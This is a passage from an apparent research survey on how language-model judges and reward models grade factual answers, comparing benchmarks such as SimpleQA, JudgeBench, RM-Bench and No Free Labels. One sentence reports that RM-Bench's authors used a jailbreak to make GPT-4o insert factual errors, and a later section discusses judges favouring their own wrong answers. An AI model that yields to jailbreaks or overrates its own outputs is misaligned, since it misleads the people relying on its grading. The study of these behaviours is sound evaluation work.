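Correct answers are often worded differently from the key, so many of these tests use a language model as the grader. For example, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, gave the model Qwen3-32B the question, the correct answer and the answer to be graded. They say the grader only has to decide whether the answer matches the key, without using its own knowledge to judge whether the answer is true.

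A reward model is given the question and the response but no answer key, so it must supply the fact itself. Suppose a question is about the Boardwalk and the correct answer is "Oasis". A grader with the key can reject "The Smiths" because it doesn't match. A reward model whose training didn't cover the Boardwalk can reject it only if the answer looks suspicious for another reason.

Developers need reward models because most questions from users have no answer key. Wang and colleagues also used their grader, which uses an answer key, to produce rewards for training. This was possible only because they trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers.

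The grader must label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not certain" are both correct, because the instructions allow hedging if the answer contains the right information and nothing that contradicts it. "The Smiths" is incorrect and "I don't know" is not attempted. Wang and colleagues give no credit for either, so an admission of ignorance counts the same as a false answer in their SimpleQA scores.

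Even matching answers to a key takes some knowledge and judgement. If the key is "George Orwell" and the answer is "Eric Blair", the grader has to know that these are the same person. The instructions require numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the key, yet one of their examples accepts "1.75" when the key gives a height of 1.73 metres.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

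SimpleQA's contractors compared each new question with four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was incorrect, they had to write a different question. TruthfulQA did something similar with its first batch, dropping questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. RewardBench 2 kept items on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed, which instead favours facts that models get right.

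To see how much this matters, suppose a pool has 600 easy questions, which every model answers correctly 98% of the time, and 400 hard ones, which every model answers correctly 40% of the time. Suppose also that the models' mistakes are independent and that labellers choose among four responses, as in RewardBench 2:

| Rule | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
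| At least one of four model answers is wrong | 47 | 390 | 89% |
| Two model labellers choose the same response | 576 | 112 | 16% |

The agreement rule keeps so few hard questions because both labellers are right on only 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). They choose the same wrong response on another 12%, so 48 of the 112 hard questions kept have a wrong label. A reward model could therefore do very well on a test built by agreement and still be unable to judge most of the facts in SimpleQA.

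How a benchmark's questions are selected has a very large effect on scores. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on several benchmarks with the same grader. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 56.4% on TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia and quiz-league websites, but only 23.7% on PopQA, 5.0% on SimpleQA and 4.6% on SimpleQA Verified. Frontier models do much better (Google reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025), but 8 billion parameters is a common size for reward models. If a reward model's knowledge is similar to that of Qwen3-8B, it can't produce the answer to most SimpleQA questions, so it would have to rely on recognising answers that it can't recall.

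One explanation in the previous section for PopQA's weak correlation with RewardBench 2 was that a policy of this size often gives the reward model no correct response to choose. The PopQA result also supports this explanation.

Neither way of choosing questions gives a representative sample of what people ask. SimpleQA overrepresents obscure facts, so a low score there doesn't mean a model is usually wrong. RewardBench 2 starts from real user questions but loses many of the difficult ones.

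### Turning a keyed benchmark into a reward-model test

Researchers can combine the advantages of a key with a test of what the reward model knows. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and sample many responses from one policy.
2. Mark each response correct or incorrect against the key.
3. Drop the question if all the responses are correct or all are incorrect.
4. Hide the key and the marks, and ask the reward model to score the responses.
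5. Count how often a correct response gets a higher score than the incorrect ones.

Suppose 10 of 32 responses to the Boardwalk question name Oasis. The responses can then form 10 × 22 = 220 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The key determines which response in each pair should win, but the reward model isn't given the key.

The last step measures accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on how errors in rewards affect training, notes that researchers can calculate accuracy from people's preferences without knowing the ground-truth reward. For a factual question, an answer key gives stronger evidence than preferences do, but only about whether the response is correct.

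The third step also removes facts that the policy always or never gets right, so the test mostly covers facts that the policy half knows. This makes sense for best-of-N sampling, where the reward model can't help if every response is wrong. But it makes the test depend on the policy as well as the answer key. If researchers converted SimpleQA using responses from Qwen3-8B, they would probably lose most of the questions because none of the responses to them would be correct.

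### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built this way, called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One half measures agreement with people's votes on chatbot responses. The other half measures correctness, using five existing benchmarks. The two that depend most on knowledge are MMLU-Pro, which has college-level exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

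For each benchmark, they selected up to 500 questions for each of four policies, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, and sampled 32 responses to every question. They marked each response using the benchmark's own check, such as matching the letter of the chosen option. They then dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, with exceptions for benchmarks that offer few options. A question that a policy answers correctly 5% of the time would pass this filter about 7% of the time. The final correctness set has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each.

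The filter is stricter than the third step above because a policy can pick the right option on a multiple-choice question by luck and give nonsensical reasons for it. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so some "correct" responses may contain as many false claims as the incorrect ones.

To compare reward models with generative judges, Frick and colleagues took five pairs from each set of 32 responses, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair. Guessing gives 50%:

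| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 (Arena-Hard prompt) | 81% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Arena-Hard prompt) | 73% | 56% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 57% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 53% |

None of these reward models, which are now old, scored above 59% on GPQA. If a reward model always ranks a pair correctly when it has the necessary knowledge and guesses otherwise, a score of 59% means it had the knowledge for only 18% of the pairs. Larger models didn't always score higher. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, did worse on MMLU-Pro than Athene, with 70 billion.

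The prompt had a large effect on generative judges. With a different prompt, Claude 3.5's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 81% to 66%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 71% to 57%. The better prompt, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, asks the judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses, so the judge in effect makes its own answer key. This helps when the judge can recall the fact but isn't using it, though it can do harm if the judge's answer is wrong.

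Frick and colleagues also measured how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of responses grew from 1 to 32. More responses raise the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that the reward model gives a wrong one a high score. On the coding benchmark, the second effect was larger for many reward models, so their choices got worse with more responses.

### JudgeBench and the limits of reasoning

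Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, made a smaller and harder test. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o and kept questions that it answered both correctly and incorrectly. They reasoned that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Because one model wrote both responses in a pair, the style differs little, which leaves a judge fewer clues besides the content. The knowledge part has 154 pairs based on MMLU-Pro, and another part with 98 pairs tests reasoning:

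| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (scalar) | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (scalar) | 63.0% | 53.1% |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20.4 points on the reasoning part but only 4.5 points on the knowledge part. The knowledge part has 154 pairs, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4 points, which makes the 4.5-point gain uncertain.

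Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest why. On TriviaQA, reasoning turned 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right, but also 7.5% from right to wrong. For example, a model asked which country administers Christmas Island correctly said Australia when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and said the United Kingdom. Reasoning can derive the answer to a logic puzzle from the question, but it can't derive an arbitrary fact that the model doesn't have.

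In Tan and colleagues' test, reward models have a better chance of succeeding by luck than generative judges. The researchers showed each pair to a generative judge twice, with the order reversed, and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so a judge that flips a coin each time would be right only 25% of the time. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order doesn't matter and guessing gives 50%. This difference makes it misleading to compare InternLM2-20B-Reward with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the same knowledge score, or to conclude, as Tan and colleagues do, that reward models are on a par with much more powerful general-purpose models.

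Suppose again that each judge is always right when it has the necessary knowledge and guesses otherwise. A score of 62.3% then means that Claude had the knowledge for about 50% of the pairs, while InternLM2 had it for about 25%. If Claude tended to choose the first response when it was unsure, it would score zero on those pairs, and the share for which it had the knowledge would be higher than 50%. The results from Preference Proxy Evaluations also suggest that Claude had the necessary knowledge more often than InternLM2. Both kinds of judge would score 50% by guessing on that test, and on MMLU-Pro Claude 3.5 scored 81% while InternLM2 scored 68%.

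Against this different baseline, GPT-4o's 50.7% on the knowledge part is about twice the score of a judge that flips a coin, though Tan and colleagues describe its overall result as only slightly better than random guessing.

Four models were also given the problems to solve directly, to test whether judging is easier than answering. On the knowledge part, every model scored higher as a judge than as a solver, by margins ranging from about one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 16 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (49.4% against 33.1%). Seeing the right answer plausibly helped some models recognise it. However, the size of the difference is hard to interpret, because a solver had up to ten options and a judge had to be right twice.

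The result also depends on which policy wrote the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% across the whole benchmark but only 44.8% on another set of pairs it wrote itself. GPT-4o, which wrote the original pairs, did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own. Claude's pairs were therefore harder for both models, especially Claude. A developer who wants to predict a reward model's performance should test it on responses from the policy it will score.

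### Changing one word

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced errors deliberately. For the chat part, they took prompts about factual knowledge from an existing collection and had GPT-4o answer them. They then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and that each altered version contained an error. Of 519 prompts, 183 remained after this check according to the paper's text, but 129 according to its table of statistics.

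In one example, the correct response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. An altered version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon. One reward model scored the true sentence 4.48 and the false one 4.47. A longer false version, which added a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the true sentence a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short false one and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one.

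To test this effect of style systematically, Liu and colleagues wrote every response in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared every version of the true response with every version of the false one. Across all four parts of the benchmark, which also cover maths, code and safety, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was 89.0% accurate when the true response was more elaborate in style, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% when the false one was more elaborate.

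In the chat part, the longer false responses differ from the true ones more than the example suggests. The short true and false responses both average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the detailed false responses average 406 tokens and the detailed true ones 351. A reward model that favours longer responses would therefore make more mistakes even when the styles match.

Frick and colleagues object to deliberately altered responses because the way errors are produced affects what they look like. RewardBench 2 likewise found that induced errors are easier to detect than natural ones. But pairs with natural errors sampled from a policy differ in many ways at once, so when a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the result doesn't show which difference caused it. Liu and colleagues' short pairs isolate the fact. The two designs are complementary, and a reward model that fails on the changed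 word has a problem however the error was produced.

Scores have risen a lot since 2024. Skywork's developers reported in 2025 that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, up from 70.1% and 62.3% for the earlier Skywork model of the same size. Better training could explain much of the improvement, but the audit of RewardBench 2 found that the new model agreed unusually often with wrong benchmark labels, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

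### The two families compared

The table sets the benchmarks for language models beside the tests for reward models and judges:

| Test | Source of the right answer | Choice of questions | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Two people who agree | At least one of four model answers wrong | Answer from memory |
| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA's key, corrected | Balanced selection from SimpleQA | Answer from memory |
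| TruthfulQA | Lists of true and false answers | Common misconceptions | Answer from memory |
| PopQA | Wikidata | Famous and obscure subjects | Answer from memory |
| FACTS Parametric | Wikipedia | Trivia of interest to users | Answer from memory |
| FACTS Search | Reference answers | Questions that call for search | Answer with a search tool |
| AA-Omniscience | Authoritative sources | 42 topics, many of them professional | Answer or abstain |
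| RewardBench 2 (Factuality) | Two models that agree | Real user questions | Find the accurate response among four |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (MMLU-Pro) | Exam key | Policy right 10–90% of the time | Rank responses without the key |
| JudgeBench (knowledge) | Exam key | GPT-4o both right and wrong | Choose between two without the key |
| RM-Bench (chat) | Human annotators | Factual prompts from an existing collection | Choose between two without the key |

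You can't directly infer a language model's score in the lower rows from its score in the upper rows, because most of the upper tests require recall and the lower ones require recognition. A judge also has to reject well-written false answers, which a model answering from memory isn't given.

### Reused questions, wrong keys and grader mistakes

Converted tests reuse public questions, so developers may have trained on them. Of the eight earlier reward-model tests that Malik and colleagues list, only the human-preference half of Preference Proxy Evaluations uses prompts that were not already public. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination in the maths and code parts of the original RewardBench, where the best model reached 97%, because many reward models are trained on one of the benchmark's source datasets. Memorising an answer key teaches a reward model only the facts in the test, so its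 score overstates how well it will judge other facts.

Reusing questions also weakens claims that a test predicts performance elsewhere. If researchers test a reward model on MMLU-Pro questions and then use it for best-of-N sampling on MMLU-Pro, a high correlation between the two results is expected. RewardBench 2 avoids this by using unreleased prompts, but those had no answer key, so it needed models to label the responses. New questions with reliable keys would solve both problems, but would require paying people to research every answer.

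Questions with keys tend to have short answers. A SimpleQA answer is one name, date or number, and an MMLU-Pro response ends in a single letter. Real responses often contain dozens of claims, and a key for the final answer checks only that answer. A response could reach the right letter through two false statements and still count as correct.

Keys contain mistakes too, and choosing questions that models get wrong makes wrong keys more common. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the question looks difficult and stays in. Suppose contractors write 100 questions and give wrong answers to 2 of them. If both of those questions survive, along with 30% of the other 98, then 2 of the remaining 31.4 questions, or 6.4%, have wrong keys. SimpleQA used a second contractor to catch such cases. In a converted test, the response that repeats the key's mistake is counted as correct, so a reward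 model that has learned the truth loses points.

Graders also make mistakes when the answer key is right. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people and language models grade answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The graders had reference answers and only needed to reply "correct" or "incorrect". People agreed with the majority human verdict at 0.96 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. The best models, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached 0.88.

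The judges usually caught wrong names but often missed incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as too vague because it left out the numbers for the last three. That standard is rather strict, so some of the disagreement is about how precise an answer must be. Less excusably, some judges rejected answers identical to a reference answer, and Llama-2 70B often accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

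Thakur and colleagues also estimated how lenient each judge was when it went wrong. In their model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$. The chance of accepting a false answer is $(1 - P_c)P_+$, which is about 9% for GPT-4 Turbo (0.13 × 0.69) and about 34% for Llama-2 70B (0.34 × 0.99).

These judges are obsolete, and the newer grader in *Why Don't You Know?* agreed with a human almost every time. But even a small error rate matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose a grader is right 98% of the time and a policy answers correctly 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader accepts 98 of the 100 correct ones and 18 of the 900 false ones, so 16% of the responses marked correct are false. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk in JudgeBench by checking each response with both an automatic rule and GPT-4o-mini,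 and dropping it if the two disagreed. When they inspected the disagreements, they found the rule had rejected correct answers because of their formatting. Without the second check, a judge could have earned points by preferring tidy formatting.

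## How a judge grades answers it does not know itself

Without an answer key, a judge's accuracy depends on how many of the facts it has learned. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the questions in a test. Its overall accuracy is then

$$A = k\,A_{\text{known}} + (1-k)\,A_{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms on the right are its accuracy on questions it knows and on questions it doesn't. Take a judge that picks the true response in 95% of pairs when it knows the answer and in 55% when it doesn't:

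| Share of questions known (k) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 67% |

A developer who sees the 91% might reasonably trust this judge, but on one question in ten it is barely better than a coin. If the developer then uses it on harder questions, its accuracy falls although the judge hasn't changed. The share k can vary a lot. Qwen3-8B recalled 56.4% of the answers in TriviaQA and 5.0% of those in SimpleQA. A judge with the same knowledge, and the accuracies assumed above, would score about 78% on pairs from TriviaQA and 57% on pairs from SimpleQA. (It might do better if it recognises answers that it can't recall, a possibility discussed below.)

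### Splitting results by what the judge can answer

To measure this split, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) had language models answer a set of questions and people mark the answers. It then used the same models as judges and compared their verdicts with the human ones, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision, though the models date from 2024.

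Financial analysts wrote 160 of the questions, with reference answers, and each took about an hour to write and check. The other 40 are maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. The researchers collected three human verdicts on each response and dropped the 14% of responses whose verdicts had no clear majority. GPT-4o got 68.1% of the finance questions right, and Yi 1.5 34B got 36.3%.

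Five of the six models also served as judges. In the pairwise test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to choose between them. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human reference answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human verdicts, where 0 is what guessing would achieve:

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
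|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
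| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose the correct response in about 89% of pairs when it had answered the question correctly and in about 65% when it hadn't.

Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder to grade for other reasons, such as longer solutions. The last column helps separate these reasons from missing knowledge, because it adds a reference answer to the same questions. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two rows shrinks from 0.48 to 0.09, so most of the gap came from not having the right answer. The gap also shrinks for Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen. Yi is the exception, with a gap of 0.18 without a reference and 0.21 with one, so a weak judge can grade hard questions poorly even when given the answer.

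Every judge graded more accurately with its own answer as the reference, but only on questions it could answer. GPT-4o gained about 4 points of accuracy on those questions and lost about 7 on the rest. By that estimate, the technique improves overall accuracy only if the judge can answer more than about 64% of the questions. The Arena-Hard prompt from the previous section also asks the judge to write its own answer first, so the prompt's good results on MMLU-Pro may not carry over to questions that the judge mostly gets wrong.

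Krumdick and colleagues also had judges mark single responses as correct or incorrect. A human reference raised Qwen 2.5 7B's kappa to 0.63 over all questions, while GPT-4o scored 0.47 without a reference. The small model graded better with the answer than the much stronger model did without it.

The researchers also ran five reward models on the pairs, all leaders on the original RewardBench. Their kappas were between 0.24 and 0.44, meaning they ranked 62% to 72% of the pairs correctly. METEOR, a 2005 formula that compares a response's wording with the reference answer's, reached 0.28. That is a poor result for the reward models, although METEOR had the reference and they didn't. The paper doesn't split these results by whether the model knew the answer, which would be difficult because a scalar reward model can't answer questions.

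One feature of the design favours the human reference. The annotators had the same reference answers as the judges, and their instructions were to grade as if the reference was correct. A judge with that reference would therefore agree with the annotators even where the reference was wrong. The references are careful but not perfect. One answer about a loan uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99, while the question gives $550,750,000. (The difference is too small to change the rounded result.)

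### What a wrong reference does

Krumdick and colleagues checked how much of the benefit depends on the reference being correct. They took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave the judges five kinds of reference. For the deliberately wrong ones, people edited the human references to reach a false conclusion in the same style. These are the kappas across all five judges:

| Reference | All these questions | Judge's own answer correct | Judge's own answer incorrect |
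|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Using GPT-4o's verified answers as references gave most of the benefit of using human references. This partly answers the worry about the annotators' instructions, since the annotators did not use GPT-4o's answers as their reference. The result also means that developers can let a model draft the references if people check them.

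Checking the reference answers is essential. MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they reviewed were wrong or had invalid reasoning. In one, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with an area of 3 had an area of 0.

Wrong references did the most damage on questions the judge had answered correctly itself, where they cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions it had answered incorrectly, they made almost no difference because agreement was already low. A judge that always followed the wrong references would reject nearly every response and get a kappa of about 0, so the judges evidently didn't always follow them. Most of the deviations were mistakes, such as judging that a response matched the reference when it didn't. But GPT-4o sometimes identified the reference as false and overruled it. In one case,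 the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o still accepted the correct response.

The table also shows why the formula at the start of this section uses accuracy. With a reference from a different question, kappa is 0.50 overall, higher than on either group of questions. A judge can raise its overall kappa just by accepting more responses to the easier questions. Suppose 90% of responses to easy questions are correct and 10% of responses to hard questions are. A judge that accepts 90% of the easy group and 10% of the hard group at random can't tell correct responses from incorrect ones on any question, so its kappa within each group is 0. If the groups are the same size, its overall kappa is still 0.64.

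### Missing facts and failed calculations

*No Free Labels* separates questions that a model answers correctly from questions that it doesn't, which isn't quite the same as separating facts it knows from facts it doesn't. One pair of questions concerns IFRS 16, an accounting standard for leases. The first asks how the standard treats short or low-value leases, which is mostly recall. The second gives the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks for the effect on one year's accounts, so a model that knows the standard can still get the arithmetic wrong. The total of $21,000 is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for nine months, and subtracting the $3,000 already paid leaves $4,875 to accrue.

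For a reward model, the two failures need different remedies. More reasoning might fix the arithmetic, but JudgeBench's results suggested that it helps much less with a missing fact. The label is noisy because it rests on one sampled answer per question. If a model gets a question right half the time, the question is equally likely to land in either group. This mixes the two groups and probably makes the measured gap smaller than the real one.

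The nearest evidence on pure recall is a single case. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models on closed-book questions, using other language models as judges. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Twelve answers hardly affect the average over a large set of questions, so the problem would not be visible in the judge's overall accuracy.

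Such a failure could come from ignorance or from a false belief. A judge that has never learned the capital of West Germany might reject "Bonn" because it can't confirm the answer, while another might reject it because it associates Germany with Berlin. Either way, the errors fall on one category of facts, which makes them worse for training than the same number of errors spread at random. The formula uses a single k, so it also can't show when a judge knows 90% of the facts in a test but almost none in one category.

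### Accepting answers it cannot check

Several studies find that judges tend to be generous when they don't know the answer themselves. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested what judge models knew about a task, then had them grade answers with and without a reference, in three languages. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings, though that figure is the most extreme and not typical. A comparison with human annotations on part of the data showed that the reversals were generally right.

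Ratings show the same tendency. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, and the same judge often gave the same response a different rating on another run. The paper's explanation is that most responses seem good in isolation. This is a particular problem for best-of-N sampling, because a judge that gives most candidates the top rating ends up choosing among them by chance.

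A judge that has a reference answer can instead err by rejecting correct responses. The overly strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* had the official answers, and it wrongly rejected responses mainly when the official answer was short and the response gave more specific details. The few wrong answers it accepted were often generic and left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

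Whether a judge is generous or strict has a large effect on its accuracy, even if it has no idea which answers are true. Suppose a policy answers 100 hard questions and gets 20 right. One judge accepts 80% of the answers at random and another accepts 20%. The table includes balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on true answers and its accuracy on false ones:

| | Generous judge | Strict judge |
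|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 16 | 4 |
| False answers accepted | 64 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 32% | 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Share of accepted answers that are false | 80% | 80% |

The strict judge looks twice as accurate only because most of the answers are false. Balanced accuracy shows that neither judge can tell true answers from false ones. Unless half of the answers are true, accuracy on single answers is therefore a misleading measure of whether a judge recognises facts.

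### Expert fields

Judges are at a disadvantage in fields where most people would also need an expert. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in dietetics and mental health. They argued that an ordinary user may fail to notice a mistake about a dietary restriction and is unlikely to keep up with the latest clinical guidelines, and that language models might miss such things too. According to Krumdick and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 agreed only moderately with the professionals on 25 questions. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long obsolete and 25 questions is a very small sample.

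Later work suggests that missing facts are only part of the difficulty, since a judge that knew every relevant statute could still misjudge how well an answer applied them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' written work averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and grades from another language model differed substantially from human grades.

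Expert labels can also be unreliable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay to which three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. Claude 4.6 Opus gave it 5.5, Gemini 6 and GPT-5.4 Pro 5.5. The essay reached the right conclusion without naming Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. The examiner who gave 1 point considered this almost fatal, while another found the provision implicit in the answer. GPT-5.4 Pro also noticed the omission, so it didn't lack the relevant knowledge. The disagreement was about how many points to deduct. It would be a mistake to treat that disagreement as a factual error by the judge, or to treat the judge's closeness to the human average (5.3) as proof of accuracy. Bavaresco (2025), which compared language models with human judges on many datasets, likewise found that agreement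 varied with the humans' expertise and the property being judged.

### Is checking easier than answering?

In mathematics, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are correct. If facts worked the same way, a reward model could grade answers it couldn't produce itself, and so could supervise a policy with more factual knowledge than its own.

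Facts have no equivalent of multiplying the factors, but a judge can still benefit from seeing an answer in three situations.

Seeing the answer may help the judge recall the relevant fact. This may explain why models were better at picking out correct answers than at producing them, both in the experiments of Calderon and colleagues and on JudgeBench's knowledge questions.

A judge can also reject an answer because it conflicts with something the judge has learned. For example, a judge that has learned that the Smiths played their first gig at the Ritz in Manchester can reject "The Smiths played their first gig at the Boardwalk" even if it has never come across the Boardwalk.

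Finally, when two answers contradict each other, rejecting one supports the other. The judge that ruled out The Smiths would pick Oasis from the pair without knowing anything about Oasis's first gig. If it saw only "Oasis", its knowledge of The Smiths would not help.

A judge can't work out an arbitrary detail from other things it knows. Suppose two responses give different days in August 1991 for an Oasis gig. A judge might reject 1981 because it has learned when the band formed, but it has no reason to prefer one day in August to another unless it has learned the date of the gig. Names of minor officials, page numbers and exact measurements are usually arbitrary in the same way.

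The benefit of partial knowledge is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge doesn't know the answer but can rule out a share q of the false answers it sees, never rules out a true one, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy on pairs is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

The 55% in the example at the start of this section corresponds to q = 0.1, and GPT-4o's 65% on the questions it had got wrong corresponds to q = 0.3. On balanced pairs without ties, q equals kappa, so the earlier table gives rough values for the other judges: 0.39 for Llama, 0.21 for Qwen, 0.13 for Yi and nothing for Phi-4. The objection is therefore partly right. Most of the judges did better than guessing on questions they had failed to answer, but even the best could rule out fewer than half of the false answers.

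The format then determines how useful this is. Take the judge with q = 0.3:

| Task | Result | If it had no information |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between one true and one false response | 65% correct | 50% |
| Find the one true response among four | 35% correct | 25% |
| Accept or reject one response, accepting unless it can rule it out | Accepts 70% of false answers | Accepts 100% |

The middle row assumes that the judge can rule out each false response independently of the others. A judge that scores 65% on pairs would accept seven out of ten false answers when marking them one at a time, which is how a reward based on correctness usually works.

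Grading a policy's answers is harder because its natural errors tend to seem plausible to a judge with similar training, so q is probably lower for these errors than for random wrong answers. The judge could be worse than useless if it shares a false belief with the policy, because it would prefer the false answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on what information a judge needs, tested whether a judge without a reference catches fewer errors on questions that attract more varied answers. It found no sign of this, with a rank correlation of +0.06, about what chance would produce. This isn't strong evidence against the idea. In a related test in the same paper, 101 of the 166 questions were at the maximum of the measure, so there was little variation to analyse. Variety among answers also differs from arbitrariness. A question about a date may attract only two popular answers,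 and a judge that hasn't learned the date still can't choose between them.

### Models as judges of their own answers

The most direct test of whether checking is easier than answering is to ask a model to check its own work. If checking draws on knowledge the model didn't use in answering, the model should catch many of its own mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues compared how often judges accepted their own incorrect responses with how often they accepted other models' incorrect responses. On average, the judges accepted their own more often with every type of reference, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or had their own answer as the reference.

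Krumdick and colleagues treat this gap as self-preference, a tendency of models to overrate their own writing. But missing knowledge would produce a gap even without self-preference. A judge's own incorrect responses are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' incorrect responses include many to questions the judge could answer, and it would catch most of those. To isolate self-preference, one would have to compare how the judge grades its own errors and other models' errors on the same questions.

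A correct reference answer removes most of the difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues found that the human reference reduced errors and narrowed the gap between how judges treated their own responses and others'. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had earlier found that judges with reference answers did not significantly favour their own responses. Models that had answered a question incorrectly still graded responses to it accurately once they had the reference, so they could evidently compare two answers well enough but had lacked the fact.

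### Measuring the split for a particular judge

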